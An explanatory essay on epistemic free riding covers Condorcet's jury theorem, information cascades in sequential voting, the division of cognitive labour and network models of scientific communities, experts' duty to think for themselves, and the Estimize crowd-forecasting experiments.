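# Epistemic free riding: relying on others' inquiry and what it costs group accuracy

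## What epistemic free riding is, and the voting model behind it

Epistemic free riding means adopting the results of other people's inquiry while contributing no independent judgment or evidence to the group. A judgment is independent here if, given the facts, its chance of being right does not depend on how others judged. The term comes from economics, where a free rider enjoys a shared good without contributing to it. In epistemic free riding, the shared good is the group's accuracy, and free riders avoid the work, and sometimes the embarrassment, of judging for themselves. They often become more accurate individually, but the group becomes less accurate than it could have been.

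The term covers both setting aside one's own judgment to follow others and skipping the inquiry altogether. Suppose a committee of nine has to choose between two candidates for a job. One member reads both files and prefers Adams, but hears four colleagues speak up for Baker and votes for Baker. Another member also votes for Baker, without opening the files. Neither vote adds to the information the committee already had. The chair could still recover the first member's judgment by asking, but the second member never formed one.

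Relying on others is often not free riding. A traveller who asks a local which bus goes to the station trusts the answer over her own guess because the local is better placed to know. This is deference, and it does no harm because nobody needed the traveller's own opinion. Deference becomes free riding only when the group needed the judgment that the person withheld. Tebben and Waterman (2014), in *Epistemic Free Riders and Reasons to Trust Testimony*, use the term differently, for people who benefit from a community of trustworthy testimony without doing their share of evaluating and correcting others. Graham, Bachman and colleagues (2015), in *Epistemic Evaluations*, compare that share to the price of a train ticket.

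### Condorcet's jury theorem

To say what a group loses, one needs an account of what it could have had. The usual starting point is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. A group has to settle a question with two possible answers, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and it decides by majority vote. The theorem needs three conditions:

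- Competence: each juror has the same chance p of judging correctly, and p is above one half.
- Independence: given the true answer, one juror's judgment carries no information about another's.
- Private judgment voting: each juror votes for the answer that he or she privately thinks correct.

If these hold and the number of jurors is odd (which rules out ties), the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. This is true even if each juror is only moderately accurate. With p = 0.6, the probability that the majority is right is 0.648 for 3 jurors, about 0.75 for 11, and about 0.98 for 101. For the same reason, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 will very rarely land heads in fewer than half of a hundred tosses.

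Real groups fall short of this even when nobody copies anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) stresses that votes can be correlated without any juror influencing another, because jurors hear the same witnesses and learn from the same textbooks. Holding those shared influences fixed might restore independence, but some of the fixed circumstances will mislead jurors into being wrong more often than right, and then the competence condition fails. On a more careful version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence points to the right answer. If the evidence misleads in one case out of ten, adding jurors cannot raise the group's accuracy above 0.9. The figure of 0.98 is therefore an upper limit, and losses measured against it are the largest that free riding could cause.

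### What happens when jurors know the theorem

In *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?*, List and Pettit (2003) asked how understanding Condorcet's theorem affects the people it describes. Karl Popper had noted that a theory about people can stop being true of them once they learn it. A juror who knows the theorem knows that the majority is a better judge than she is. This gives her a reason to vote with the majority, but the theorem's conditions forbid her from doing so.

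Their argument depends on a measure of how strongly a vote supports a hypothesis. This support is the logarithm of the ratio between the vote's probability if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a juror of competence p, it is log(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.6, a vote for guilt is 1.5 times as likely when the defendant is guilty, and the support is about 0.41 in natural logarithms. The support from independent votes adds up, and opposing votes cancel, so a lead of m votes has support m × log(p/(1−p)). If both answers were equally likely to begin with, the leading side is right with probability pᵐ/(pᵐ + (1−p)ᵐ). At p = 0.6, this probability is 0.60 for a lead of one, 0.69 for a lead of two and 0.98 for a lead of ten. Because only the size of the lead matters, a vote of 51 to 49 gives the same support as a vote of 6 to 4.

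The measure's conditional form, conditional support, is how much one more vote adds to the case for a claim once the other votes are known. When jurors judge independently, it equals the ordinary support, so the hundredth vote adds as much as the first. This is why large juries are so accurate, and it no longer holds when jurors copy each other.

Jurors can revise their views without making the group less accurate. In List and Pettit's most benign scenario, the jurors truthfully tell each other their private judgments before voting, and then everybody votes with the majority of those judgments. The vote is unanimous, and the votes are no longer independent. Yet the verdict is exactly as reliable as before, 0.75 for eleven jurors, because every private judgment was counted before its owner gave it up. The final vote does hide the margin, since private judgments split 6 to 5 and 10 to 1 both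 produce a vote of 11 to 0, although the majority is right with probability 0.60 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. Discarding a judgment therefore amounts to free riding only when it happens before the group has heard that judgment.

The problem arises when the jurors vote one after another by show of hands and each wants to be right personally. A juror's pay or reputation may depend on her record, but List and Pettit also mention the unselfish motive of a scientist who wants to teach students the truth. Suppose ten jurors have voted honestly and the eleventh believes they did. If she votes her own judgment, she is right with probability 0.60. If she votes with the majority of all eleven judgments, including hers, she is right with probability 0.75. Her vote, taken alone, is then better evidence, and its support rises from 0.41 to about 1.12. But its conditional support drops to zero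 unless the first ten were tied, because anyone who had seen those ten votes could have predicted hers.

A single free rider who votes last does not change the verdict, because one vote cannot overturn a lead of two. But she makes observers overconfident if they take all eleven votes for independent. If the first ten votes split 7 to 3 and she makes it 8 to 3, observers see a lead of five, which would give the majority a 0.88 probability of being right. The correct probability is 0.84, because the independent votes lead by only four.

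When everybody reasons as she does, the verdict becomes less reliable. List and Pettit give an example with ten jurors of competence 0.6. The true answer is 1, and six of the jurors privately judge that it is. If all ten voted on their private judgments, the verdict would be right, 6 to 4, whatever order they spoke in. If each juror instead follows the majority of the earlier votes plus his or her own judgment, the order determines the verdict. The table shows two orders that List and Pettit describe.

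| Place in the order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order A: private judgment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Order A: vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order B: private judgment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Order B: vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In order B, all six jurors who had the right answer vote against it, and the group is unanimously wrong. Across all the orders in which these ten jurors could speak, the verdict is wrong in 22 out of every 105, or about 21 per cent. This figure is calculated from the example; List and Pettit do not give it.

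### What copying costs a large group

The same rule yields the cost for a group of any size. What follows is again a calculation, under List and Pettit's assumptions.

When the votes are level, the next juror has no majority to follow and votes her own judgment, which puts one side ahead by one. If the juror after her agrees with that side, the lead grows to two. If he disagrees, his judgment exactly balances the lead, he votes as he privately thinks, and the votes are level again. Once a side leads by two, a single contrary judgment can't balance the lead, so every later juror votes with that side whatever he or she thinks. Economists call this an information cascade, in which people follow those before them and ignore their own evidence, so later opinions add no information.

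From a level position, then, the next two votes are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1−p)². Otherwise they split and the process starts afresh. Since a split changes nothing, the chance that the sequence eventually locks on the right answer is

p² / (p² + (1−p)²),

which at p = 0.6 is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69. This is also the chance that a lead of two honest votes is right, and it could hardly be otherwise, because a lead of two is all the evidence the group ever uses. The number of jurors does not appear in the formula. On average the lock comes after about four votes, and by the tenth it has come in 97 cases out of 100. A thousand jurors voting in this way do about as well as an honest majority of five (0.68), whereas 101 honest jurors reach 0.98.

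The result barely depends on how jurors break ties. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) surveys the economic literature on cascades. In its basic model, a juror whose judgment exactly balances the lead tosses a coin. A second vote that matches the first may then reflect only the coin toss, and the chance of a correct cascade becomes p(p+1)/(2(1−p+p²)), or 0.63 at p = 0.6.

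The economists' model also settles a worry that List and Pettit raise about their own argument. List and Pettit's jurors each believe that the earlier ones voted honestly, and the two concede that this belief may not survive among people who all understand the temptation. In the economists' model, everyone knows that the later votes are copies but still copies them, because a juror's single judgment cannot outweigh the votes at the start of the line. Jurors who realise how little evidence a long run of agreement rests on will change course on modest new evidence, so these cascades are fragile. Jurors who take each copy for a fresh judgment instead grow surer with every vote.

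### Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but if everyone defects, all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. List and Pettit deny that sequential voting has this structure. The juror is tempted to follow the majority because she thinks its members judged for themselves. If she thought they were all copying, they argue, she would have no reason to join them and would return to her own judgment. This is right about a majority in which nobody judged independently, but in a cascade the first voters did judge for themselves, and following them is still better than relying on oneself. List and Pettit's broader point still holds, since a vote is worth copying because somebody else voted on their own judgment.

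List and Pettit find something much closer to the classic dilemma in a scenario where each member can form a sound judgment, but only with time and effort. The members care that the group is right and care little about being right themselves. An example is a large committee that has to read a pile of submissions for a prize. Whether or not the others do their reading, one more careful vote will hardly matter unless it is pivotal, meaning that the others are evenly split. With eleven jurors of competence 0.6, that happens one time in five. With 101, it happens about one time in a hundred, and a careful vote, compared with a random one, then improves the group's chance of being right by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Apart from that small effect, each member would most like to be the only one who skips the reading and least like to be the only one who does it. List and Pettit think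 these conditions are less common than those of sequential voting, but possible.

Here people skip inquiry, whereas the voters in sequence discarded judgments they had already made. People can also skip inquiry when they want to be right themselves, and skipping then does more damage than discarding. Bikhchandani and colleagues let each person in the sequence choose whether to pay for a private judgment. The first person pays if the price is low enough. The second sees the first person's choice and works out that a judgment of equal quality could at most produce a tie. A tie gives no positive reason to choose differently, so the judgment isn't worth paying for at any price. Everyone after that reasons the same way. The whole group then relies on one person's judgment and is right with probability 0.60, against 0.69 when judgments are free and people only discard them.

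More recently, Rich and Liu (2024) reopened the question of the dilemma in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*. Developing a remark by the philosopher David Coady, they treat sticking to one's own evidence in a cascade as a form of cooperation. They simulated ten people who guess in turn which of two urns an experimenter has chosen, each after privately drawing one ball that points to the right urn two times in three. The third person is best placed to stop a cascade. If she goes by her own ball when it conflicts with the first two guesses, her accuracy drops from 74 to 67 per cent. The people in fifth to tenth place gain two or three points each, for a total gain of about fourteen points among the others.

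In a single round she gets nothing back for this. The dilemma appears when the group plays repeatedly and people change places. Rich and Liu round the benefit up to three points and leave out the first, second and fourth places, where people neither lose nor gain. Let q be the chance of being the one who loses among the remaining places. Everyone is then better off under general cooperation if 3(1−q) exceeds 7q, that is, if q is below 3/10. In a group of ten, q is 1/7. The rounding makes this condition a little easier to meet. With the average gain from their own table, the threshold drops to about 1/4, but 1/7 is still below that.

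The two papers therefore disagree less than their labels suggest, since one is about a single vote and the other about a community that votes repeatedly. Rich and Liu want to explain why people in laboratories and in daily life often refuse to follow the crowd. If the refusal is cooperation, reciprocity or a reputation for independence could make it rational. But someone who votes with the crowd may have copied it or may honestly agree, so the others cannot easily tell whom to reward. Rich and Liu admit that their simplifications greatly limit what one can conclude about real groups. Much of the refusal may have a more ordinary cause, which List and Pettit had already proposed.

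### Two ways out

People may grant in the abstract that their colleagues are as able as they are, but find this hard to believe once most of those colleagues disagree with them. They then revise their opinion of the colleagues and keep their opinion of the case. List and Pettit call this a happy flaw, and quote Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people see their own wit close up and everyone else's from far away. It is a mistake in reasoning, because people's grounds for judging their colleagues competent did not depend on how the vote went. But it also leads people to keep expressing their private judgments. In the coin-tossing model of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a second juror who slightly overrates her own judgment never tosses the coin, and by their formula this alone raises the chance of a correct cascade from 0.63 to 0.66.

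The flaw helps only in some settings. After a truthful deliberation, when the majority view incorporates everyone's judgment, it makes people hold out when they should give way. It also doesn't help the committee with the pile of submissions, whose members skip the reading because one vote has so little effect.

The other remedy is institutional. Everyone votes at once or in secret, with no prior disclosure of who thinks what, so jurors cannot see a majority to follow. List and Pettit would still allow a discussion in which people raise considerations that others may have missed, without saying which side they favor. They acknowledge that secrecy rules out benign deliberation as well as harmful copying, and that members lose the chance to question one another's judgments. In a large committee, it may even encourage people to skip the work, since nobody will ever ask them to defend their vote.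 On the job committee, a secret ballot would probably bring out the suppressed vote for Adams, but it would give the member who hasn't opened the files no reason to do so.

Secrecy also does not stop a juror from reasoning about votes she cannot see. If a conviction requires unanimity, her vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty. If they have, and they judged honestly, they are probably right, so she may vote guilty against her own judgment. List and Pettit take this case from a 1998 analysis of jury verdicts by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who recommend replacing unanimity with a special majority. Simple majority voting also leaves some incentives of this kind.

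Some courts keep the vote open but change its order. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and Bikhchandani and colleagues note that US Navy courts do something similar. This order guards against an especially quick cascade. If the first voter is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, the second already has reason to follow, and the group ends up with one person's judgment. Having the best-informed judges vote last delays a cascade but doesn't prevent one, unless each new voter knows more than all the earlier voters combined.

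None of these devices helps a scientific community much. Its members reach their conclusions at different times and publish them, so anyone who arrives late can see what the majority thinks.

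## Models of research communities: who should inquire for themselves

Scientists also differ from jurors in that they choose what to work on, and their choices determine what evidence the community will have later. A community can therefore lose accuracy because too many people work on the same thing, even when everybody works hard and reports honestly.

### Dividing the work

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a community of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so everyone uses it. But only model-building would have worked, so the chemists never find the answer.

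The division of cognitive labour is the spread of a community's inquirers over different questions, methods or theories. To find the best spread, Kitcher gives each method a return function, the chance that it yields the answer when n people work on it. In the simplest version this chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance of success with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly the chance approaches p as more people join.

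The same formula applies in a small example with six researchers and two methods, exactly one of which is right. Method A is right with probability 0.7 and method B with probability 0.3. If n researchers work on the right method, they find the answer with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Researchers working on the wrong method find nothing.

| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the group succeeds |
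|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.689 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.828 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.875 |

The best division puts four researchers on A and two on B, which gives the group a success probability of 0.7 × (1 − 1/16) + 0.3 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.881. Yet if asked which method is likelier to succeed, each of the six would correctly pick A. A sixth person on A adds only about one percentage point to the group's chance of success, because five others are already working on it. The same person would add fifteen points as the first to try B. Adding more researchers helps little if they all choose A. Twelve researchers on A succeed with probability 0.70, whereas seven on A and five on B succeed with probability 0.985.

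Kitcher next suggested that selfish researchers might do better than high-minded ones. Suppose that those who worked on the successful method share the credit equally. With all six on A, each can expect 0.689/6, or 0.115, of the total credit. Someone who moves alone to B can expect 0.15, so one person moves, and the group's chance of success rises to 0.828. No one else moves, because each of the five still on A now expects 0.136 and would expect only 0.113 after joining the one on B. The single move closes nearly three quarters of the gap between the worst division and the best.

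Self-interest is less effective at spreading researchers across methods when a method needs a critical mass of people before it yields anything. A researcher who switches to such a method alone achieves nothing, so nobody switches, and Kitcher found that a large community can stay stuck on one method. He suggested that laboratory directors help, since a director who switches methods takes a whole group along.

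Researchers can divide their work between theories without disagreeing about which is more likely to be true. The two researchers on B may agree with everyone else that A is more likely, and the group loses nothing by their agreeing. Kitcher doubted that separating work from belief solves the problem, because a person who cares only about her own beliefs would also want to work on the likelier theory, since work on a theory that is probably false will probably produce more falsehoods. She has a reason to choose B only once she considers what the others are doing and wants the community to succeed. Kitcher's historical example is Alexander du Toit, a geologist who went on developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Du Toit's decision to continue benefited geology, even though it may have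 been unreasonable for him.

### When sharing results hurts

In Kitcher's solution, the hope of a prize leads some scientists to work on theories they believe are wrong. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), looked for a solution that would let everyone work on the theory they think is best. He borrowed a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Philosophers call it a bandit model, after the slot machine, because a player can learn how often a machine pays only by playing it.

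1. Doctors can choose between two treatments. The old one works half the time, and everybody knows this. The new one works either slightly more often or slightly less often, and nobody knows which. In the simulations it is in fact better, with a success rate of 0.501.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment she currently favours.
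3. She treats a batch of 1,000 patients.
4. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours in the network.
5. She revises her belief by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on evidence, and the next round begins.

Doctors learn about the new treatment only by using it. If they all return to the old one, they get no further evidence and never discover their mistake.

Zollman shows how this can happen with four researchers, whose degrees of belief that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two most optimistic researchers test it, and by bad luck each gets a result that is more likely if the treatment is worse (0.6) than if it is better (0.4). If the treatment is in fact better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. When all four researchers pool the results, their beliefs drop to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody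 tests the new treatment again. Had the most optimistic researcher seen only her own result, her belief would have dropped only to 0.56, and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then ran the full model 10,000 times on each of several networks, including a ring, where each person sees only the two people next to her, and a complete network, where everybody sees everything. At every group size he tried, from a few people to about ten, the ring settled on the better treatment more often than the complete network but took much longer. He also tested every possible network of six people. Their chances of success ranged from a little over 0.8 to nearly 0.9, and their average time to success ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group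 in two. The five fastest had every possible link or were missing at most three. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched treatment in the complete network as in the most reliable one.

The sparse networks gain transient diversity, a period in which a community keeps testing rival options before it settles on one. The history of stomach ulcer research shows how a community can go wrong without it. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Researchers largely stopped looking for some twenty years and treated ulcers as a problem of excess acid. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005 for discovering that this bacterium is the main cause of ulcers.

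Keeping researchers ignorant of each other's results may rarely be the right remedy. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that sparse networks help only when the problem is hard. With ten researchers and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51, and disappeared at 0.525 and above. Large groups also gain little from sparse networks. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rate, the complete network got the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring got it in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

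Choosing the wrong treatment arguably does little harm when the two are this hard to tell apart. With success rates of 0.501 and 0.500, it means one fewer cure per thousand patients. The effect matters more when the question is which theory is true. It also matters more when studies are small, since the ring's advantage grew as Rosenstock and colleagues reduced the batch size. Even then, they would rather have researchers persist with unpromising options, or apply stricter standards of evidence, than keep good data from them. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, add that anything that maintains diversity can also do harm by delaying consensus on a theory that deserves it.

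Zollman's researchers share evidence but don't copy one another's conclusions. Each one weighs all the data she has and acts on her own verdict, so she is not free riding in List and Pettit's sense. In the complete network, as in a cascade, a little bad luck at the start can fix the outcome for good. But nobody in Zollman's network ever gathered the missing evidence, whereas in a cascade it exists in people's private judgments and a secret ballot could bring it out.

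### Who runs the risky trials

Free riding becomes possible once researchers can choose to test an option they don't favour. Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, used a model in which each researcher usually chooses the option with the best record so far, but with a small probability tries the other. The safe option always yields zero. The better option yields one on average, but its results vary so much (standard deviation nine) that a single trial comes out below zero about 46% of the time. A few bad trials can easily put researchers off it.

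Since everyone in a connected community sees the results, a researcher learns as much from a colleague's trial as from her own, without the burden of running it. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, describes the consequence as a free-rider problem, in which every scientist should want to avoid risky experiments and let others run them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher loses 3 units by running a trial and that the result is worth 1 unit to each of eight researchers, including her. Each trial gives the group a net gain of 5 units but leaves the researcher who runs it with a net loss of 2, so nobody runs one. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, unlike List and Pettit's sequential vote. It most resembles their example of a committee whose members skip reading a pile of submissions. Experimenters have since looked for this free-rider problem in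 the laboratory.

Kummerfeld and Zollman conclude that science left to itself can be inefficient, and that in some situations institutions should encourage unpopular, risky work. Credit of the kind Kitcher described might provide some of that encouragement, since researchers who make a discovery get more credit than those who only read about it. O'Connor's simulations give a reason for doubt. In her model, the most successful laboratories train the people who found the next ones. Risky work did well if its rewards were large, but declined when successful risk-takers could not pass on to their students whatever had made them succeed.

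Whether sharing helps also depends on how much researchers explore. As Rosenstock and colleagues report, Kummerfeld and Zollman found that the ring did better than the complete network when researchers seldom explored, and worse when they explored a lot. Seeing everyone's results does not harm the group's accuracy if researchers keep testing both options.

### Yielding to colleagues while the work goes on

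No one in these models gives up an opinion because a colleague holds a different one. *The Mix Matters*, a 2025 preprint by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, added this kind of influence to a bandit model. Groups of three to twelve members shared all their data and chose between options with success rates of 0.501 and 0.500. At the end of each round, the members also told each other how good they thought each option was. In some groups, they ignored each other's opinions. In others, they moved to the average opinion, or kept their own but held it less firmly, so that new evidence would shift it more.

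When researchers always tested the option they currently favoured, groups whose members yielded to one another by averaging their opinions settled on the better option significantly less often than groups whose members stood firm. After averaging, everyone had the same favourite and tested the same option, so one misleading batch of results could turn the whole group away from the other option. Yielding in this way resembles jurors setting aside their own judgment, except that the researchers have already shared their evidence and the harm comes from which option they test next.

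Groups that averaged their opinions did as well as groups that did not if each researcher tried the less favoured option in just one round out of 200 on average. Inertia helped less. When researchers waited ten rounds before leaving an option that had come to look worse, groups that did not average their opinions still did better. With a wait of fifty rounds, a group of ten was right in 93.1 per cent of runs if its members averaged their opinions and in 95.7 per cent if they did not.

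Yielding therefore hurts a group mainly when people choose what to work on according to their beliefs, which Kitcher's two researchers on B don't do. The model may even overstate the harm. Its researchers have all seen the same data, so a colleague's opinion tells them only what that colleague believed at the start. In real life, a colleague who disagrees may know something the others don't, which makes her opinion useful.

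However, exploration is not always possible. Justin and colleagues point out that an experiment in physics may need enormously expensive equipment, and that doctors may not keep giving patients a drug they believe is much worse. A community can defer safely if its members keep exploring, but even where exploration is possible, each researcher has an incentive to leave it to others.

### What experts owe to others

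A researcher may wonder why she should make up her own mind when a colleague who is just as likely to be right has already done so. Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, calls this the puzzle of epistemic autonomy. By autonomy he means critically evaluating a claim and reaching one's own verdict on that basis, which usually doesn't make the person who does it more accurate. He argues that it helps other people. Laypeople have to rely on what experts agree on, and a consensus is more likely to be correct, other things being equal, if the experts who share it judged for themselves. He concludes that experts on a topic owe it to others to think for themselves about that topic, while laypeople have no such duty and should defer.

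Dellsén's example is the 97 per cent of experts who agree that human activity has contributed to global warming. Suppose a small group of powerful scientists had first proposed the idea and all other climate scientists had accepted it on their word. The figure would still be 97 per cent, but it would give a layperson no more reason to believe in human-caused warming than the original group's announcement alone, since the rest would have agreed even if that group had been wrong. In List and Pettit's terms, the conditional support of several thousand opinions would be zero. He thinks the real community is nothing like this, because its members evaluate the theory for themselves, often on different evidence.

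The example is convincing for the imaginary case but harder to apply to the real one, because a layperson sees the percentage and not how it came about. Independence alone would not produce 97 per cent agreement. If climate scientists judged independently and each was right 60 per cent of the time, about 60 per cent of them would agree on the right answer. Agreement of 97 per cent means that individual scientists are very reliable on this question, or that they share some strong influence, which may be good evidence or one another's opinions. Dellsén's claim that they are independent enough is plausible, but he does not measure their independence.

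Some philosophers hold that nobody should be autonomous in this way. On Dellsén's account, Linda Zagzebski argues that it is incoherent for a person who wants the truth to prefer her own conclusion to that of an equally trustworthy peer, because she is then treating herself as more trustworthy without reason. Michael Huemer argues that thinking critically for oneself is irresponsible when more reliable methods are available, such as asking an expert. Dellsén objects that Zagzebski and Huemer do not explain why people evolved to think things through and to admire others who do. This objection is weak, because people have evolved many habits they would be better off without.

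His own theory contains a better one. Both arguments assume that a person thinks for herself in order to be right. An expert who does so for the sake of those who rely on her need not think she is any better than her colleagues. Huemer's advice also works only if some people ignore it, since some of the experts everyone consults must have thought for themselves.

Zagzebski's argument still has some force against Dellsén's demand that experts resist deferring to one another. An expert who knows that most of her equally able colleagues disagree with her has evidence that she is wrong, whatever laypeople need from her. But laypeople only need her to form a judgment and make it public before she defers, like the jurors who told each other their private judgments and then all voted with the majority. She could then believe whatever the total evidence supports, counting her colleagues' opinions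 as part of it. This leaves experts with a duty to inquire and to report what they conclude. That duty is demanding in practice, because surveys of experts usually record what they have come to believe, not what each would have concluded alone.

Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, defends laypeople who want to think for themselves. He agrees with Dellsén that one more novice looking into climate change will probably not improve what society knows about it. The benefits go mostly to the novice. A student who believes on her professor's word that a rule of logic is valid gains understanding when she sees why it is. Even a failed attempt can teach her what the debate is about and what her own limits are. Dellsén denies that understanding requires autonomy, because a student can learn from a teacher how the pieces of an explanation fit together without asking whether the teacher is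 right. Matheson wants people to go further and weigh the reasons themselves, but he adds that they can still adopt the experts' answer.

Another benefit Matheson identifies bears more directly on free riding. In his example, Bill believes on the word of a reliable source that butter is healthier than margarine. If Bill hears that certain studies were flawed, he can't tell whether his belief depended on them. If he hears of a new study in favour of butter, he can't tell whether his source had already counted it, so he risks becoming more confident than he should, like the observers who mistook a copied vote for an independent one. Knowing the reasons behind the expert's view would protect him from this, even though he would contribute nothing to the experts' consensus.

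Dellsén's rule is simple to follow for a climate scientist or a complete outsider, but many people are neither. In a young or small field, a newcomer may rely on a few senior figures for most of her views, while people outside the field already count her opinion as an expert's.

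## Experiments on copying, exploring and group accuracy

Estimize is a website where anyone can forecast a company's quarterly earnings per share. It publishes the average of its users' forecasts, called the consensus forecast. In the site's early years, users could see the current consensus and each other's forecasts before entering their own. Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, used the site's records of what each user had viewed to measure how seeing this information affected individual forecasts and the consensus.

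### Looking before forecasting

The records cover 38,115 forecasts of 2,147 earnings announcements between March 2012 and March 2015. A third of the 2,516 users were financial professionals, and many of the others were students or worked in information technology. Da and Huang counted users as having looked at others' forecasts if they kept the page showing them open for more than five seconds. Among forecasts of the same announcement, those made after looking were more accurate by about 0.7 cents a share on average. But when Da and Huang averaged the two kinds of forecast separately for each announcement, the average of those made without looking was closer to the actual earnings 59 per cent of the time.

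This comparison is not quite fair. Da and Huang worried that users might look mainly when they had little information of their own. Users had also looked before making only about a third of the forecasts, so the average of the remaining forecasts usually included more of them, and larger averages tend to be more accurate anyway.

In 2015, Estimize ran an experiment with Da and Huang that removes both problems. For randomly chosen stocks, the site hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users, who could still see the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the nearest one made within 24 hours by a user who could see everything. The blind forecasts were individually worse by about 0.2 cents. But in the 103 announcements with at least 15 such pairs, the blind consensus was more accurate 62 times.

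Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, which looks like a mistake. A sign test gives about 0.02, the probability of getting at least 62 heads in 103 tosses of a fair coin. The experiment still supports their conclusion, but far less strongly than the published p-value suggests.

In a pilot covering 13 of these announcements, Da and Huang also compared the same users' forecasts before and after they saw other people's. As soon as blind users entered a forecast, the site showed them everyone else's and let them change their own, which about half did within ten minutes. The blind consensus was more accurate than the revised one ten times, less accurate twice and equally accurate once. The differences in Da and Huang's table add up to 3.2 cents a share for the ten wins and also 3.2 cents for the two losses, with nearly all of the losses coming from one company, Gilead. In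 this small sample, then, the blind consensus was no closer to the truth on average.

Because of these results, Estimize began hiding other users' forecasts by default in November 2015. For the same 1,641 stocks, its consensus beat the Wall Street consensus 57 per cent of the time before the change and 64 per cent of the time in the following year. The change may have helped, although users could also have improved for other reasons.

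The consensus on the site could suffer without anyone copying foolishly. Da and Huang estimate that users gave their own information more weight than was best for their own accuracy, and that looking at others' forecasts moved them towards the best weight but not past it. List and Pettit's argument predicts this pattern. Da and Huang add that overconfident users may have been good for the consensus, as in List and Pettit's happy flaw.

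Users gave their own information even less weight when the page included forecasts by many influential users. Da and Huang measured influence partly with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. By this measure, a user was influential if many others, or a few influential others, looked at their forecasts. Influence was unrelated to accuracy in this analysis, although the paper later describes influential users as more accurate on average. When influential users raised their forecasts while the company's stock was doing badly, the final consensus tended to become less accurate because later users followed them.

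### Why better forecasters can make a worse average

The result seems paradoxical, but it follows from an identity that holds for any set of forecasts. Write z for the truth, f for an individual forecast and c for the consensus. Each forecaster's error, f − z, is the sum of f − c and c − z. If one squares this sum and averages over all forecasters, the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves

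(c − z)² = average of (f − z)² − average of (f − c)².

The squared error of the consensus therefore equals the average squared individual error minus the diversity of the forecasts, which is their average squared distance from the consensus. Suppose the true value is 10 and two groups of four people make the following forecasts.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 7, 11, 12, 14 | 11, 12, 12, 13 |
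| Consensus | 11 | 12 |
| Average squared individual error | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Diversity | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error of the consensus | 1 | 4 |

The members of group 2 are better forecasters, but they all err in the same direction. In group 1, the forecast of 7 offsets those that are too high. On Estimize, the forecasters who had looked at others' forecasts had the lower average error for 54 per cent of announcements, but their forecasts were more diverse for only 41 per cent.

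*The Wisdom of Intellectually Humble Networks* (2025) states that social influence helps a group if it reduces individual error by more than it reduces diversity. Losing diversity is not harmful in itself. If everyone in group 1 saw the final consensus of 11 and moved halfway towards it, the forecasts would become 9, 11, 11.5 and 12.5. Average individual error would drop from 7.5 to about 2.6, and the consensus would still be 11. This matches List and Pettit's benign case, in which jurors hear every private judgment before any of them abandons their own.

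Copying in sequence harms group accuracy because it gives early estimates too much weight. Suppose four people have equally good, independent estimates and report in turn, each giving the midpoint between their own estimate and the average of the reports so far. The first person's estimate influences every later report, so it gets 55 per cent of the weight in the consensus (the average of the four reports) instead of the 25 per cent it should have, while the last person's gets only 12.5 per cent. Compared with independent reporting, the expected squared error is 43 per cent lower for an individual report on average, but 48 per cent higher for the consensus. Da and Huang found some evidence of this effect on Estimize, where early errors were more likely to persist into the final days before an announcement if more of the late forecasters had looked at earlier forecasts.

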